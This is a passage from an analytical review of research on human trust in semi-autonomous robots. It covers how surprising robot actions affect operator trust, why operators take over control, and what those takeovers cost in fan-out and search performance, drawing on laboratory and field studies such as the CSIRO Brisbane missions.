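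There are other explanations, though. Misses are easier to notice when the task is easy, so participants may have been more aware of how often the aid failed. An aid that misses the obvious may also deserve less trust, whether or not its errors surprise anyone. The experiment fits the idea that unexpected errors reduce trust more than expected ones, but doesn't establish it.

In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), students used an automated aid to help them decide whether photographs of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. They began by assuming that the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more.

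One would expect this if surprise contributes to the loss of trust. Someone who knows that an aid confuses shadows with soldiers will see a mistake over a shadow as an example of a known weakness. But the explanation raised trust even when the aid did not deserve it. These participants seem to have taken errors less seriously when they understood them, even though knowing why a machine fails doesn't make it fail less often.

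### What the meta-analyses add

Peter Hancock and colleagues published meta-analyses of research on trust in robots in 2011 and 2021. According to Mangalindan and colleagues, the first found that factors related to the robot influenced trust most, followed by the environment, while personal factors such as personality and expertise mattered least. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* gives the results of the second as follows.

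| Factor | Correlation with trust | Confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.65 | 66 |
| Robot's attributes | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 24 |
| Person's ability | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 12 |
| Team | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.38 | 8 |
| Person's characteristics | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 | 19 |
| Task | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 | 13 |

A correlation of 0.60 means performance accounts for about 36% of the variation in trust, compared with about 3% for the task. Personal factors no longer come clearly last. The figures are second-hand. The rows add up to 142 studies, the total for the whole analysis, so each study seems to appear under only one factor, and the table therefore compares results from different groups of people doing different things.

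The table has no row for surprise, so it doesn't show whether operators who get good results from a robot will forgive it for acting oddly. Lee and See include predictability under performance, along with reliability and ability. If Hancock and colleagues defined performance as broadly, studies of erratic robots and studies of broken ones would both count towards the 0.60.

*Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review, sorts the influences on trust using the 2011 scheme. It lists transparency, communication and behaviour separately from performance, which makes it more useful for the argument, but a list of factors can't show how much each one matters. Long field studies of people working with the same robot are also hard to find. The best substitute may be Shoshana Zuboff's research from the 1980s on workers adapting to computerised plants,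 which Lee and See cite. The workers' trust was based first on trial and error, then on understanding the technology, and finally on something like faith. A one-hour experiment probably covers only the beginning of this process, when a surprise may do the most damage.

### Surprise without failure

Experiments on trust usually vary how often a machine is right. For example, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues gave people recommendations about the dominant colour in an image and varied how reliable the recommendations were over 300 trials. Experiments on other questions can also end up changing the machine's performance. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024), 24 people steered a robot arm along a path while the robot contributed either a small or a large share of the control. The robot's share affected trust, but it affected the accuracy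 of the arm's movements more strongly, so participants may have been responding to better results rather than to autonomy.

*A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes a classification of failures that includes "expectation error" alongside system, design and user errors. This category acknowledges that expectations matter, but calling a violated expectation an error assumes that the robot did something wrong. *Believing in BERT* (2016) also doesn't separate surprise from error. It compared a reliable robot with two that had a mishap, one of which communicated and apologised. Nobody preferred the robot that had the mishap without apologising, while trust ratings for the apologetic robot did not differ significantly from those for the reliable one. The researchers concluded that unexpected behaviour "and/or error" need not harm trust if the robot is open about it. But the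 mishap was both unexpected and a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether people minded the surprise or the mistake.

The most direct test of the third premise is *Explanations and trust* (2023), an online experiment in which 148 participants watched videos of a search-and-rescue robot that first followed its planned search path and later deviated from it. The researchers chose a deviation because it need not be an error. After each search, participants saw a debriefing between the robot and its human partner. Trust declined after the deviation, as did ratings of the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity. The decline was smaller when the robot explained the deviation by describing what it had detected in its surroundings. Participants also assigned more responsibility to the robot and less to the human after the deviation.

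This supports Reitter and colleagues, especially because explanations made a difference even though the robot's action stayed the same. Much of the loss of trust must have come from what participants concluded about the deviation. But the study is limited as evidence about operators, because participants only watched recordings, with nothing to lose and no controls to use. Leaving an agreed plan may also seem like disobedience, which could explain why ratings of integrity fell. The operator in the office building had no agreement with her robot and only expected it to go straight ahead.

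A drop in trust after such a deviation can be reasonable. Suppose an operator thinks she is equally likely to have been given a good robot or a poor one. In every 100 decisions, the good robot surprises her 8 times and is right in 6 of those cases, while the poor one surprises her 20 times and is right in 4. After one surprise that she can't explain, she should lower her estimate of the chance that she has the good robot from 50% to 29% (8 out of 28). If she then learns that the robot was right, she should raise it to 60% (6 out of 10), which is higher than before the surprise.

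A surprising action that turns out to be correct can count in the robot's favour, because it shows the operator that the robot detected something she had missed. The operator in the office building took over before she learned about the glass, so she was left with the 29%.

Even an operator who waits may not give the robot enough credit. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) suggests two biases that might affect how people adjust their trust. One is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. The operator sees the minute lost to a detour but not the wheel damage it prevented. The other is a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience against the one before it. A detour would then look worse after twenty smooth rooms than on a bad morning, and the most dependable robots would lose the most trust from a single unexpected action.

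Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, argue that treating performance as the only predictor of trust may underestimate how complex the interaction is. In their task, people searched a grid on a screen together with autonomous agents that differed in both strategy and capability. A similar test with robots would compare two that find the same number of casualties, one searching rooms in the order an operator expects and the other in an order that puzzles her. If she trusted the second robot less, worse performance could not be the reason.

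### People who trust a robot too much

Reitter and colleagues worry about operators who trust a robot too little, but people can also keep following a robot that has given them good reason to stop. Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead people to a meeting room in an office building. For half of the participants, it navigated badly. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When participants came out of the room, the robot directed them to an exit, and all 26 followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in. In further trials, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't go back to the door they knew.

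Only 13 of the 26 participants had seen the robot navigate badly, so the sample is small. If all 13 followed it, the standard 95% interval for the share of such people who would follow it still runs from about 75% to 100%. Even the low end is far from the collapse of trust we would expect from the argument about surprise.

Participants, however, knew they were in an experiment. They may have assumed that no university would put them in real danger and that the researchers wanted them to follow the robot. If so, they relied on the robot without necessarily trusting it, because trust, in Lee and See's terms, requires having something to lose. This objection is hard to dismiss, since no ethics committee would approve a real fire. But it applies just as much to experiments in which people lose trust. Someone who watches a video of a robot leaving its planned path, or loses a few points when an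 aid misses a target, isn't in danger either, and may find it easy to judge the machine harshly.

The evacuees were also in a different position from a remote operator. They had a few seconds to choose a way out, and the robot appeared to be there to guide them. An operator has controls, a floor plan and the job of looking for mistakes. When the robot surprises her, she can investigate, but an evacuee may conclude that the robot is leading the way to a better exit.

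Operators can also trust a robot too much. In a project report reproduced on Grantome, Desai's collaborators state that people trusted a robot more when the researchers made them less aware of its situation, presumably because they saw fewer of its problems. This complicates the link between the first premise and the third, because a poor view of the building can also keep an operator from noticing that anything is wrong. Her trust then stays high, and a surprise might help her, as one would have helped the crew of the *Royal Majesty* at any time during 24 hours.

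## Why operators micromanage

The fourth premise in the argument by Reitter and colleagues is that an operator who trusts her robot less will start making its decisions. Her distrust reduces the robot's autonomy only if it leads her to intervene. To test the premise, researchers have to identify the interventions that do no good and then find out whether distrust caused them.

### When taking over is justified

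Part of a supervisor's job is to intervene. In *Trust and Human Intervention in Automated Systems*, Moray, Hiskes and colleagues write that operators of automated industrial systems have to intervene to cope with emergencies and to raise productivity. They add that there is little quantitative modelling of what makes people intervene.

An intervention counts as micromanagement if it doesn't improve the expected result once the operator's time is included. The expected result is an average over many similar situations, so a single outcome doesn't show whether a takeover was justified. An operator who underestimates the robot's chances of success can micromanage in good faith, because a takeover that makes the average worse may seem sensible to her.

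Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the word "disuse" for the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See describe an example in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. Micromanagement differs from disuse in that the robot is left to decide for itself, but its operator keeps correcting it. An operator who takes over in every room gets much the same result as one who never switched the autonomy on, but their initial reasons may differ.

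After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a driver refused to use a ground robot's autonomous navigation and got the robot tangled in its own network cable, according to the IEEE Spectrum news story *Robot to Human*. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, write that robots at Fukushima had various autonomous capabilities but were purely teleoperated because of a lack of trust. They blame the conservatism of industries where mistakes have grave consequences. This is disuse, and surprise probably had little to do with it, because a purely teleoperated robot makes no decisions that could surprise its operator.

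### If every surprise leads to a takeover

Suppose a robot drives a route in short legs and succeeds on 90% of them, while a person driving it by hand succeeds on 80%. One leg in five surprises the operator, and she takes over each time. Whether taking over helps depends on how the robot would have done on the surprising legs. The table compares two possibilities over 100 legs.

| | Robot would succeed on 85% of surprising legs | Robot would succeed on 60% of surprising legs |
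|---|---|---|
| Robot's successes on the 80 other legs | 73 | 78 |
| Robot's successes on the 20 surprising legs, if left alone | 17 | 12 |
| Operator's successes on the 20 surprising legs | 16 | 16 |
| Total if she never takes over | 90 | 90 |
| Total if she always takes over | 89 | 94 |

Taking over after a surprise helps only if the robot's chance of success is below 80%, the operator's own success rate. In the 85% case, the robot is less reliable when it surprises her than on the other legs, where it succeeds about 91% of the time. She is right to be suspicious, but taking over still lowers the chance of success from 85% to 80%.

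Accounting for her time could change the conclusion in the 60% case. If each takeover lasts three minutes, she spends an hour to gain four legs, or 15 minutes for each. That might not be worthwhile if a second robot is waiting for her. The example also assumes that she drives as well on surprising legs as on any others. If the surprising legs run through dark or cluttered rooms, she may well do worse on them too.

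How long she keeps control also matters. Suppose she drives the next two legs after each surprise as well, just as the operator in the office building kept steering for a few more rooms. She drives 60 legs and succeeds on 48, while the robot succeeds on 39 of the remaining 40. Together they succeed on 87 of the 100 legs, fewer than if she had never taken over, even though she had a good reason to begin each takeover.

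*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites experiments in which people and an automated aid together were less accurate than the aid alone, because the people rejected accurate recommendations.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator deciding whether to take over has to consider her own driving as well as the robot's. In his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) studied this choice in four experiments with the simulated pasteurisation plant from Lee and Moray's work on faults and trust. Participants rated their trust in the plant's three automatic controllers and their confidence in their manual control. In a 1994 article of the same title, Lee and Moray reported that people generally used automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence,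 and manual control when it was the other way round.

On this account, the same loss of trust can affect operators differently. Suppose a surprise lowers two operators' trust in a robot from 8 to 6 on a ten-point scale. One rates her own driving at 7, so she now takes over. The other rates hers at 4 and leaves the robot alone. A third operator, who rates her own driving at 9, was already steering by hand before the surprise.

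Overconfident operators can therefore micromanage a robot without distrusting it. In the route-leg example, an operator might know the robot's exact success rates, including 85% on surprising legs. If she believes she succeeds on 90% of those legs when her true rate is 80%, she will still take over. Explaining the robot to her would not help, because she is wrong about her own success rate.

Lee's model of how trust and self-confidence change over time accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. That is a lot for a model of human behaviour, but some of its success comes from including each person's bias towards manual or automatic control. In a further experiment with different faults, these biases matched people's general attitudes towards automation. Because Lee tracked trust and use side by side, the model can't show what would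 happen if trust alone changed.

Lee's fourth experiment showed that people checked automation more often when they didn't trust it. So distrust can take up an operator's attention even if she never touches the controls, and a study that counts only takeovers will miss this.

Patton found that people weighed trust against self-confidence in the same way in two other simulated jobs, managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships. Higher trust and lower self-confidence went with more use of automation. How difficult people found the work also affected how much they used the automation. In a review of earlier research, Patton argues that trust and the use of automation are related too loosely for researchers to treat one as a measure of the other, though many do.

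Some operators carry on with whatever they are already doing. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, looked at what people did before severe accidents in a simulated plant. When faults made automatic control impossible, operators switched to manual. When disturbances affected their ability to control the plant by hand, very few switched to automatic, and they kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. If robot operators behave like this, a surprise might explain why an operator takes manual control without explaining why she keeps it.

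### Firefighters in a smoke-filled tunnel

The best-known case of micromanagement in the field comes from a December 2011 exercise at a fire-service training area in Montelibretti, Italy. Kruijff (2012) describes it in *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams*, on behalf of NIFTi, the European research project that ran it. Researchers staged an accident in a real tunnel, with several cars, a truck, debris and artificial smoke. Seven people took turns operating a ground robot from a remote command post, each sitting with a mission commander, while a colleague near the tunnel flew a small drone.

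Each search lasted about 45 minutes. The robot could drive itself to a point the operator chose, and it could say aloud whether an action was possible and when it was starting. When something was unclear to the operators, they took back control, either by giving small movement commands instead of choosing destinations or by driving the robot entirely by hand.

Kruijff gives no figure for how much the firefighters drove. The statement that they drove manually "most of the time" comes from IEEE Spectrum, in what appears to be an account of the same exercise. The magazine reported that they usually took over once the robot was a few metres into the tunnel, although its software could have steered it through the wreckage while they watched the video for victims. Kruijff, who consulted on the exercise, told the magazine that they should have concentrated more on the search. IEEE Spectrum calls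 their driving micromanaging, but acknowledges that it may have improved the robot's performance. Because the definition counts the operator's time, whether the word fits depends on what the firefighters missed while steering.

The firefighters showed signs of stress, such as speaking at a higher pitch. This may have come from the smoke and time pressure rather than from distrust of the robot. In an earlier exercise, in January 2011, the same project had first responders explore a mock tunnel accident in Dortmund with a robot that made no decisions. They too showed more stress as soon as there was smoke.

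Kruijff attributes part of the frustration in Montelibretti to technical failures, and a significant part to things being unclear. He published these early observations while the team was still analysing about 200 gigabytes of data. They support a link between confusion and taking over, but they don't show that confusion led to distrust and distrust led to the takeovers. Kruijff puts the steps in a different order from Reitter and colleagues. He thinks people who can't tell what a robot is doing stop accepting its autonomy, they and the robot then lose common ground, and trust suffers as a result. If he is right, restoring trust would not stop the takeovers, because lost trust is one of their consequences.

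### Trust, understanding and the wish for control

Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, measured both trust and switching between manual and autonomous control in the same people. Twenty participants each drove a simulated robot five times through a disaster site to a victim and back. They could steer with a joypad or click on a destination and let the robot find its own way. Only the participant could switch between the two modes in one group of ten, while the robot's software could also switch in the other. In every run, the researchers disturbed the robot's laser scanner for 30 seconds and, at another time, gave the participant 30 seconds of puzzles about rotated objects, so that the participant could drive better during the first disruption and the robot during the second.

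After each run, participants rated their trust in the robot, their trust in themselves, and how well they and the robot understood each other's intentions. In both groups, trust in the robot had no significant correlation with how often participants switched or how long they spent in autonomy, although such correlations would be expected if distrust drove micromanagement. In the group where the software could also switch, participants who reported better mutual understanding made fewer switches (a correlation of −0.66) and finished sooner (−0.72).

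This is only weak evidence against the fourth premise. With ten people in a group, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the study would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about three times in ten. Almost everyone also trusted the robot, so the study provides little evidence about how distrustful operators behave. Average trust was 4.4 out of 5 where only the human could switch and 4.7 where the software could too, and participants left the robot in autonomy more than three quarters of the time.

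The result for understanding is also open to doubt, because people whose runs went smoothly may have concluded afterwards that they and the robot understood each other. But the result fits what happened in Montelibretti, where operators took over when things were unclear.

The researchers also tested whether some people hold on to the joypad because they need to be in charge. They measured locus of control, a personality trait that describes how far people believe their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. Among participants who did all the switching themselves, those with a more internal locus, meaning a stronger belief in their own control, trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.67). But they didn't switch significantly more often or use autonomy significantly less. In the other group, the trait was not significantly related to anything the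 researchers measured.

This trait went with lower trust, but not clearly with more intervention. The sample limits this finding too. On a scale from 28 to 140, where higher scores mean a more internal locus of control, all 20 participants scored between 96 and 127, so none had a strongly external locus. Chiou and colleagues expect real robot operators to have a highly internal one.

The experiments by Desai and colleagues also suggested that operators can change the point at which they take control even if their trust stays the same. Lower trust could plausibly lead an operator who thinks she drives well to micromanage, but this evidence doesn't support that as a general rule.

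### Other reasons to take the controls

An operator who trusts a robot's autonomy still has an obvious reason to take over if it is slow. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016), 23 people drove a simulated robot through a maze in three ways.

| | Average time | Average collisions | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By joystick only | 430 seconds | 2.4 | 47.8 |
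| By autonomous navigation only | 484 seconds | 0.6 | 35.2 |
| Switching freely between them | 414 seconds | 0.6 | 41.4 |

Autonomous navigation took 54 seconds longer than driving by hand, partly because the researchers had added noise to the robot's sensor readings. An operator in a hurry might therefore take the joystick even if they trusted the robot to get there safely. In the combined results, people who switched freely between the two were the fastest of all and had as few collisions as the autonomous robot, so most of their interventions can't have done much harm.

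Some switches weren't useful. Participants switched about ten times per run on average, and one switched 37 times, taking the joystick at almost every corner whether or not this helped. Participants described free switching as "more stressful and demanding" than autonomy but also "more fun", and many preferred it. Watching a robot drive down a corridor is dull, so operators may sometimes take over just to relieve boredom.

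How often people switch may also be a matter of personal style. In the first of two experiments by Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, participants drove the simulated robot again about seven months later, this time with software that could switch for them. Those who had switched often before did so again, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two occasions. When only the software could switch, it did so far less often than people had, and the runs went better than when people had done all the switching. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, but many of the human switches were probably unnecessary.

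The second experiment used a real robot in a university building, where 12 volunteers looked for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for victims. The software tracked how fast the robot was moving towards its destination and switched to autonomous navigation if progress was poor. When an operator drove up to a sign to read it, the software treated the detour as a lack of progress and took control, and the operator took it back. Chiou and colleagues call this a "conflict for control". There were about 15 switches per run, between three and four of them made by the software. When only the operator could switch, there were nine.

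Many of the volunteers said they generally trusted the software but found it intrusive at times. They had good reason to take over, because the software was pursuing the wrong goal. They also had little choice, because the interface gave them no quick way to tell the software that they wanted to look at the sign first. If a joystick is the easiest way to make a small correction, people will use it, and a record of the run will show a takeover where the operator wanted only a pause.

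Accountability could make even a well-informed operator micromanage. If her employer treats a crash under autonomy as negligence, because she should have been watching, but a crash under manual control as bad luck, she may take over from a robot she knows drives better than she does. It is less clear how mood would lead to micromanaging. An operator who is irritable after an argument on the radio might judge the robot more harshly and so trust it less, or she might just be too restless to sit and watch.

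### Telling the causes apart

Any of these causes can produce the same record of takeovers. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change one at a time while keeping the robot's choice of route the same.

| Suspected cause | What researchers could change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Tell operators that the robot has a good or a poor record | More needless takeovers among those who hear of a poor record |
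| Overconfidence | Show operators how often their own driving succeeds | Fewer takeovers, with no change in trust |
| Slow autonomy or time pressure | Make the robot faster, or relax the deadline | Fewer takeovers, with no change in trust |
| Boredom | Give operators another useful job | Fewer takeovers during uneventful stretches |
| Accountability | Change who has to answer for a crash | Takeovers change even though trust does not |
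| Interface | Add a quick way to pause the robot or give it a new goal | Less use of the joystick |
| Inertia | Prompt operators to hand back control | Shorter takeovers, but just as many |

Researchers would have to collect trust ratings before each takeover. An operator who has just struggled with a robot for five minutes may rate it badly because of that, and her low trust would then look like the reason she took over. Telling operators that a robot has a poor record also has a drawback, since they may take it as a hint that the researchers want them to step in.

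The researchers would also need to know which takeovers were needless. A plain count of switches gives the same weight to an operator who rescues a robot with a blinded laser scanner as to one who grabs the joystick at a corner the robot would have managed. Researchers could separate these cases in a simulator by saving the situation when an operator takes over and letting the robot carry on from there a hundred times. If the robot succeeds 85 times, and operators succeed 80 times out of a hundred from the same point, then taking over was a mistake, even ignoring the time it took. The identical recorded runs in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* already provide part of what this method requires.

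## What is lost when operators intervene too much

A needless takeover wastes little if it lasts ten seconds and the operator has nothing else to do. It wastes more if three other robots are standing idle or a picture of a casualty is on her screen, not yet viewed. Reitter and colleagues claim in their fifth premise that micromanagement forfeits the benefits of partial autonomy. One of those benefits, having one person run several robots, is fairly easy to quantify.

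### How many robots one person can run

Roboticists call the number of robots one operator can manage at once fan-out. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) calculates it from two average times. Neglect time is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring the robot back to its best performance.

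fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots she can attend to while the first one works alone, and the 1 counts the first robot. If each robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of her time, she can run six robots. If she distrusts them and returns to each one after 2 minutes, she can run only two, and the other four have no operator even though the robots are as capable as before.

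Staying too long has a similar effect to returning too early.

| | Robot works alone for | Each visit lasts | Robots she can run | Share of her time per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns when the robot needs her | 10 min | 2 min | 6 | 17% |
| Returns too early | 2 min | 2 min | 2 | 50% |
| Returns on time but stays too long | 10 min | 5 min | 3 | 33% |

A nervous operator could also look at each robot without taking control. Suppose she glances at it for 15 seconds every 2 minutes and otherwise leaves it alone until it needs attention. In each 12-minute cycle, she spends 1 minute on four glances and 2 minutes on the visit itself. Each robot then takes a quarter of her time, so she can run four instead of six. If she took over each time instead of glancing, she could run only two.

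### What the formula assumes

Crandall and colleagues present fan-out as an upper limit. They derive it for identical robots that work independently, so that no robot can do another's job or affect another's performance. The formula also uses averages, so it does not account for the times when two robots may need help at once.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing and recalling probably take longer when the operator has more robots. If each visit takes 3 minutes instead of 2 when she has six robots, the formula gives only 4.3 robots, so she can't run six.

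Neglect time also depends on how well the robot has to perform. An operator who insists on near-perfect performance must return sooner than one who tolerates some wandering. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that a designer could raise a robot's neglect time just by making it drive more slowly, since the robot would take longer to get stuck. One person could then run more robots, but each would get less done.

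Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, criticise the fan out formula for assuming that operators switch between robots under ideal conditions, with no false alarms. A robot can cause a false alarm by doing something correct that surprises its operator. She goes to help it, finds nothing wrong, and has used up time that another robot needed.

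The formula also assumes that an operator's visit improves the robot's performance, though Crandall and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that human interaction may lower it. An operator who steers a robot into a dead end wastes the time she spent steering and then needs more time to get it out.

### How distrust lowers fan-out

Olsen and Wood came across the effect of distrust while trying to measure neglect time. They used simulated robots that had to reach targets among trees and rocks. At first they placed a robot at random, gave it a random goal and timed how long it kept making progress. These times were consistently longer than the times people actually left the robots alone.

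Videotapes of the sessions suggested why. People often saw a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it before it got stuck, which is good supervision. They also often didn't trust a robot to solve small problems by itself, so they gave it short-term goals they believed it could reach. If the robots could have solved those problems, this looks like micromanagement. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how much a robot's working time overlapped with the user's attention, so they could not attribute the whole discrepancy to the users.

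They solved their measurement problem by timing how long each robot made progress before it stopped or its user gave it a new command. This measure fits real use better, but it mixes the robot's ability with the user's opinion of it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the two again by modeling both how long a robot can work by itself and how long a person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on how many robots a person can manage, and the actual number falls further below that limit as the two times diverge. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models predicted too many robots per person, and the new model was more accurate.

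A second study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), found the same advantage in a different test environment. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports three experiments with a model that makes the same division. He concludes that the number of agents one person can supervise depends on how well the operator's way of allocating attention matches what the robots can do, not on the robots' autonomy alone.

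These results support the fifth premise, because they show that a more autonomous robot helps an operator less if she underestimates it. Overestimating a robot also reduces the work done. Suppose she has six robots that can each work alone for 10 minutes, and she thinks they can work alone for 20. Each robot works for 12 minutes out of every 22, counting the 2 minutes she spends with it, so on average only 3.3 of the six are working. An operator may also underestimate a robot without having been surprised by it, because she has never used it before or remembers an older version of its software.

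### Twelve search missions in Brisbane

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, compared assisted and autonomous searches with real robots. The robots came from a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The team had tied for the top score in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence agency's contest for robots that search underground, but placed second on a tie-break.

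The researchers first analysed four one-hour runs in natural caves. Operators drove the robots by hand for less than 9 minutes in total, mostly to send them into new areas, which led to two additional finds. That made the researchers wonder whether the robots needed an operator at all.

They then ran twelve 30-minute missions at a test site in Brisbane, with ramps, stairs, narrow gaps and dead ends. Two operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, worked from a hut in the middle of the course. They used three or four ground robots, some on tracks and some on legs, to find 16 hidden objects, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin that stood in for a survivor. An object counted if the team identified it correctly and located it to within 5 metres.

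In the assisted missions, the operator could drive a robot, give it a destination or tell the team which areas to search first. In the autonomous missions, he could only start the robots and confirm or reject what they reported. These missions still depended on a person because the software raised many false alarms. Safety staff followed the robots in both types of mission and could stop them in an emergency.

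| | Six assisted missions | Six autonomous missions |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

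In the assisted missions, the robots made more finds, covered more ground and travelled farther. Safety also appeared better, with one emergency stop for every 563 minutes of robot time against one for every 371, but this comparison rests on only five events, and in one of them a robot fell over without anyone pressing the stop. On a standard questionnaire, however, operators rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher in the assisted missions.

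### Where the extra finds came from

Robinson and colleagues also list every object mission by mission, and these lists give a slightly different total.

| Course | Missions | Assisted finds | Autonomous finds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
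| | Total | 90 | 79 | 11 |

The autonomous missions add up to 79 finds, but the published total is 81. The extra two seem to be objects from mission 8 that the operator reviewed only after the 30 minutes were up, even though Robinson and colleagues say those two did not score. Using 79 makes assistance look slightly better.

Missions 5 and 6 account for most of the gap on either count. In mission 6, a robot squeezed through a narrow gap but then stopped exploring because the software had generated no task beyond that point. Another robot caught on temporary fencing, and the safety staff stopped it. One operator said afterwards that using the joystick to push past the obstacle, or setting a couple of waypoints, would probably have been enough. Two missions later, an autonomous team on the same course found 14 objects.

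Results were better with assistance in three of the six pairs and tied in the other three. If assistance made no difference, all three untied pairs would still favour the same side by chance a quarter of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that operators can rescue bad runs than that they improve ordinary ones.

The order of the missions may also have made assistance look less useful for finding objects, and slower for reviewing them, than it really was. On each course, every operator did the assisted run first and the autonomous run second, with the objects in the same places, so he already knew where they were in the second run. He couldn't use this knowledge to direct the robots, but it probably helped him review their pictures.

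### The survivor on the operator's screen

In mission 1, the operator directed the robots. One of them detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but he didn't review the picture until almost 11 minutes into the mission, and he reported the mannequin at 13 minutes 50 seconds. In mission 2, the robots worked autonomously and took more than 4 minutes to detect the same mannequin, but he reported it at 7 minutes 44 seconds, 6 minutes earlier than in mission 1.

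An operator had no reason to hurry, because a find scored the same if he reported it at any point before time ran out. With a real casualty, those 6 minutes could matter. Reporting was also slower on average in the assisted missions, taking about 3 minutes 24 seconds from detection, compared with 1 minute 39 seconds in the autonomous ones.

This is the kind of loss Reitter and colleagues had in mind, although these operators drove the robots by hand for only about 2 minutes per mission. Most of the time, the robots worked autonomously on tasks and priorities the operators had set. Even this light supervision took attention away from the pictures, and an operator who drove constantly would presumably have looked at them even less. One operator said he could do nothing else once he picked up the joystick, so if two robots had needed driving at once, he would have had to choose between them.

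### What the operators said about trust

Robinson and colleagues interviewed the operators after each run. One said they had both struggled with distrust for a long time: "you just want to take over because you don't trust them." He also recalled an earlier run in a cave, when they lacked confidence in the software and took over, but rolled the robots over and damaged them in the process.

That cave run is the study's closest example of the second half of the argument about surprise, because low trust led to a takeover and then a loss. However, it is one man's recollection, and he didn't say that a surprise had started the sequence. He also said that the software had improved a great deal in the previous six to twelve months, so the distrust may have been reasonable at the time.

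Watching the robots without being able to intervene raised the operators' trust. After mission 8, one said he had expected the robots' choice of paths to leave them too little time to cover the course, but they surprised him by covering it quickly. If he had been free to intervene, he might have redirected them and never found out that he was wrong. He also said the robots were more capable than he had given them credit for, though less efficient than when he could intervene. The operators expected to intervene less in future, and one recommended that newcomers start by watching autonomous runs.

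Trust and understanding did not always improve together. Even after a successful mission, the operators still couldn't always tell what the robots were trying to do. Intervening for a poor reason can also still help. One operator had been having trouble with the robots before mission 5 and said his bad mood may have made him want to intervene more, but that mission had the largest gain from assistance of the six.

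The interviews covered only two operators, both from the robots' own team, so they can't show how common these experiences are. The operators had also just steered the same course themselves, so they could compare the robots' choices with their own. A newcomer who watched the same run might not know what was impressive about it.

### Occasional guidance and constant driving

Robinson and colleagues compared some intervention with none, but to judge the fifth premise we also need to compare a little intervention with a lot. An older experiment, reported in *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005), comes closer to doing this. The participants were 107 visitors to a science exposition, aged 3 to 78, none of whom had controlled a remote robot before. Each had 60 seconds to find up to five objects in an arena they could see only through the robot's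 interface.

Some participants drove with a joystick while the software prevented collisions. For the others, the robot drove itself and let them take over briefly whenever they moved the joystick. The teams in which the robot did most of the driving performed better. A person thinking about steering has less attention left for the objects, so operators who drive constantly lose some of the benefit a good autopilot could offer.

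The participants were 14 on average and had no time to practise, so the result is weak evidence about trained operators, who drive much better. The researchers also decided who would drive, so nobody took control because of distrust. In an earlier trial, a robot started freeing itself without warning, which confused people and sometimes led to what the researchers call a "fight for control". They changed the software so that the robot asked for permission first. This prevented the struggle but gave the operator another question to answer.

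### Operators who resist a schedule

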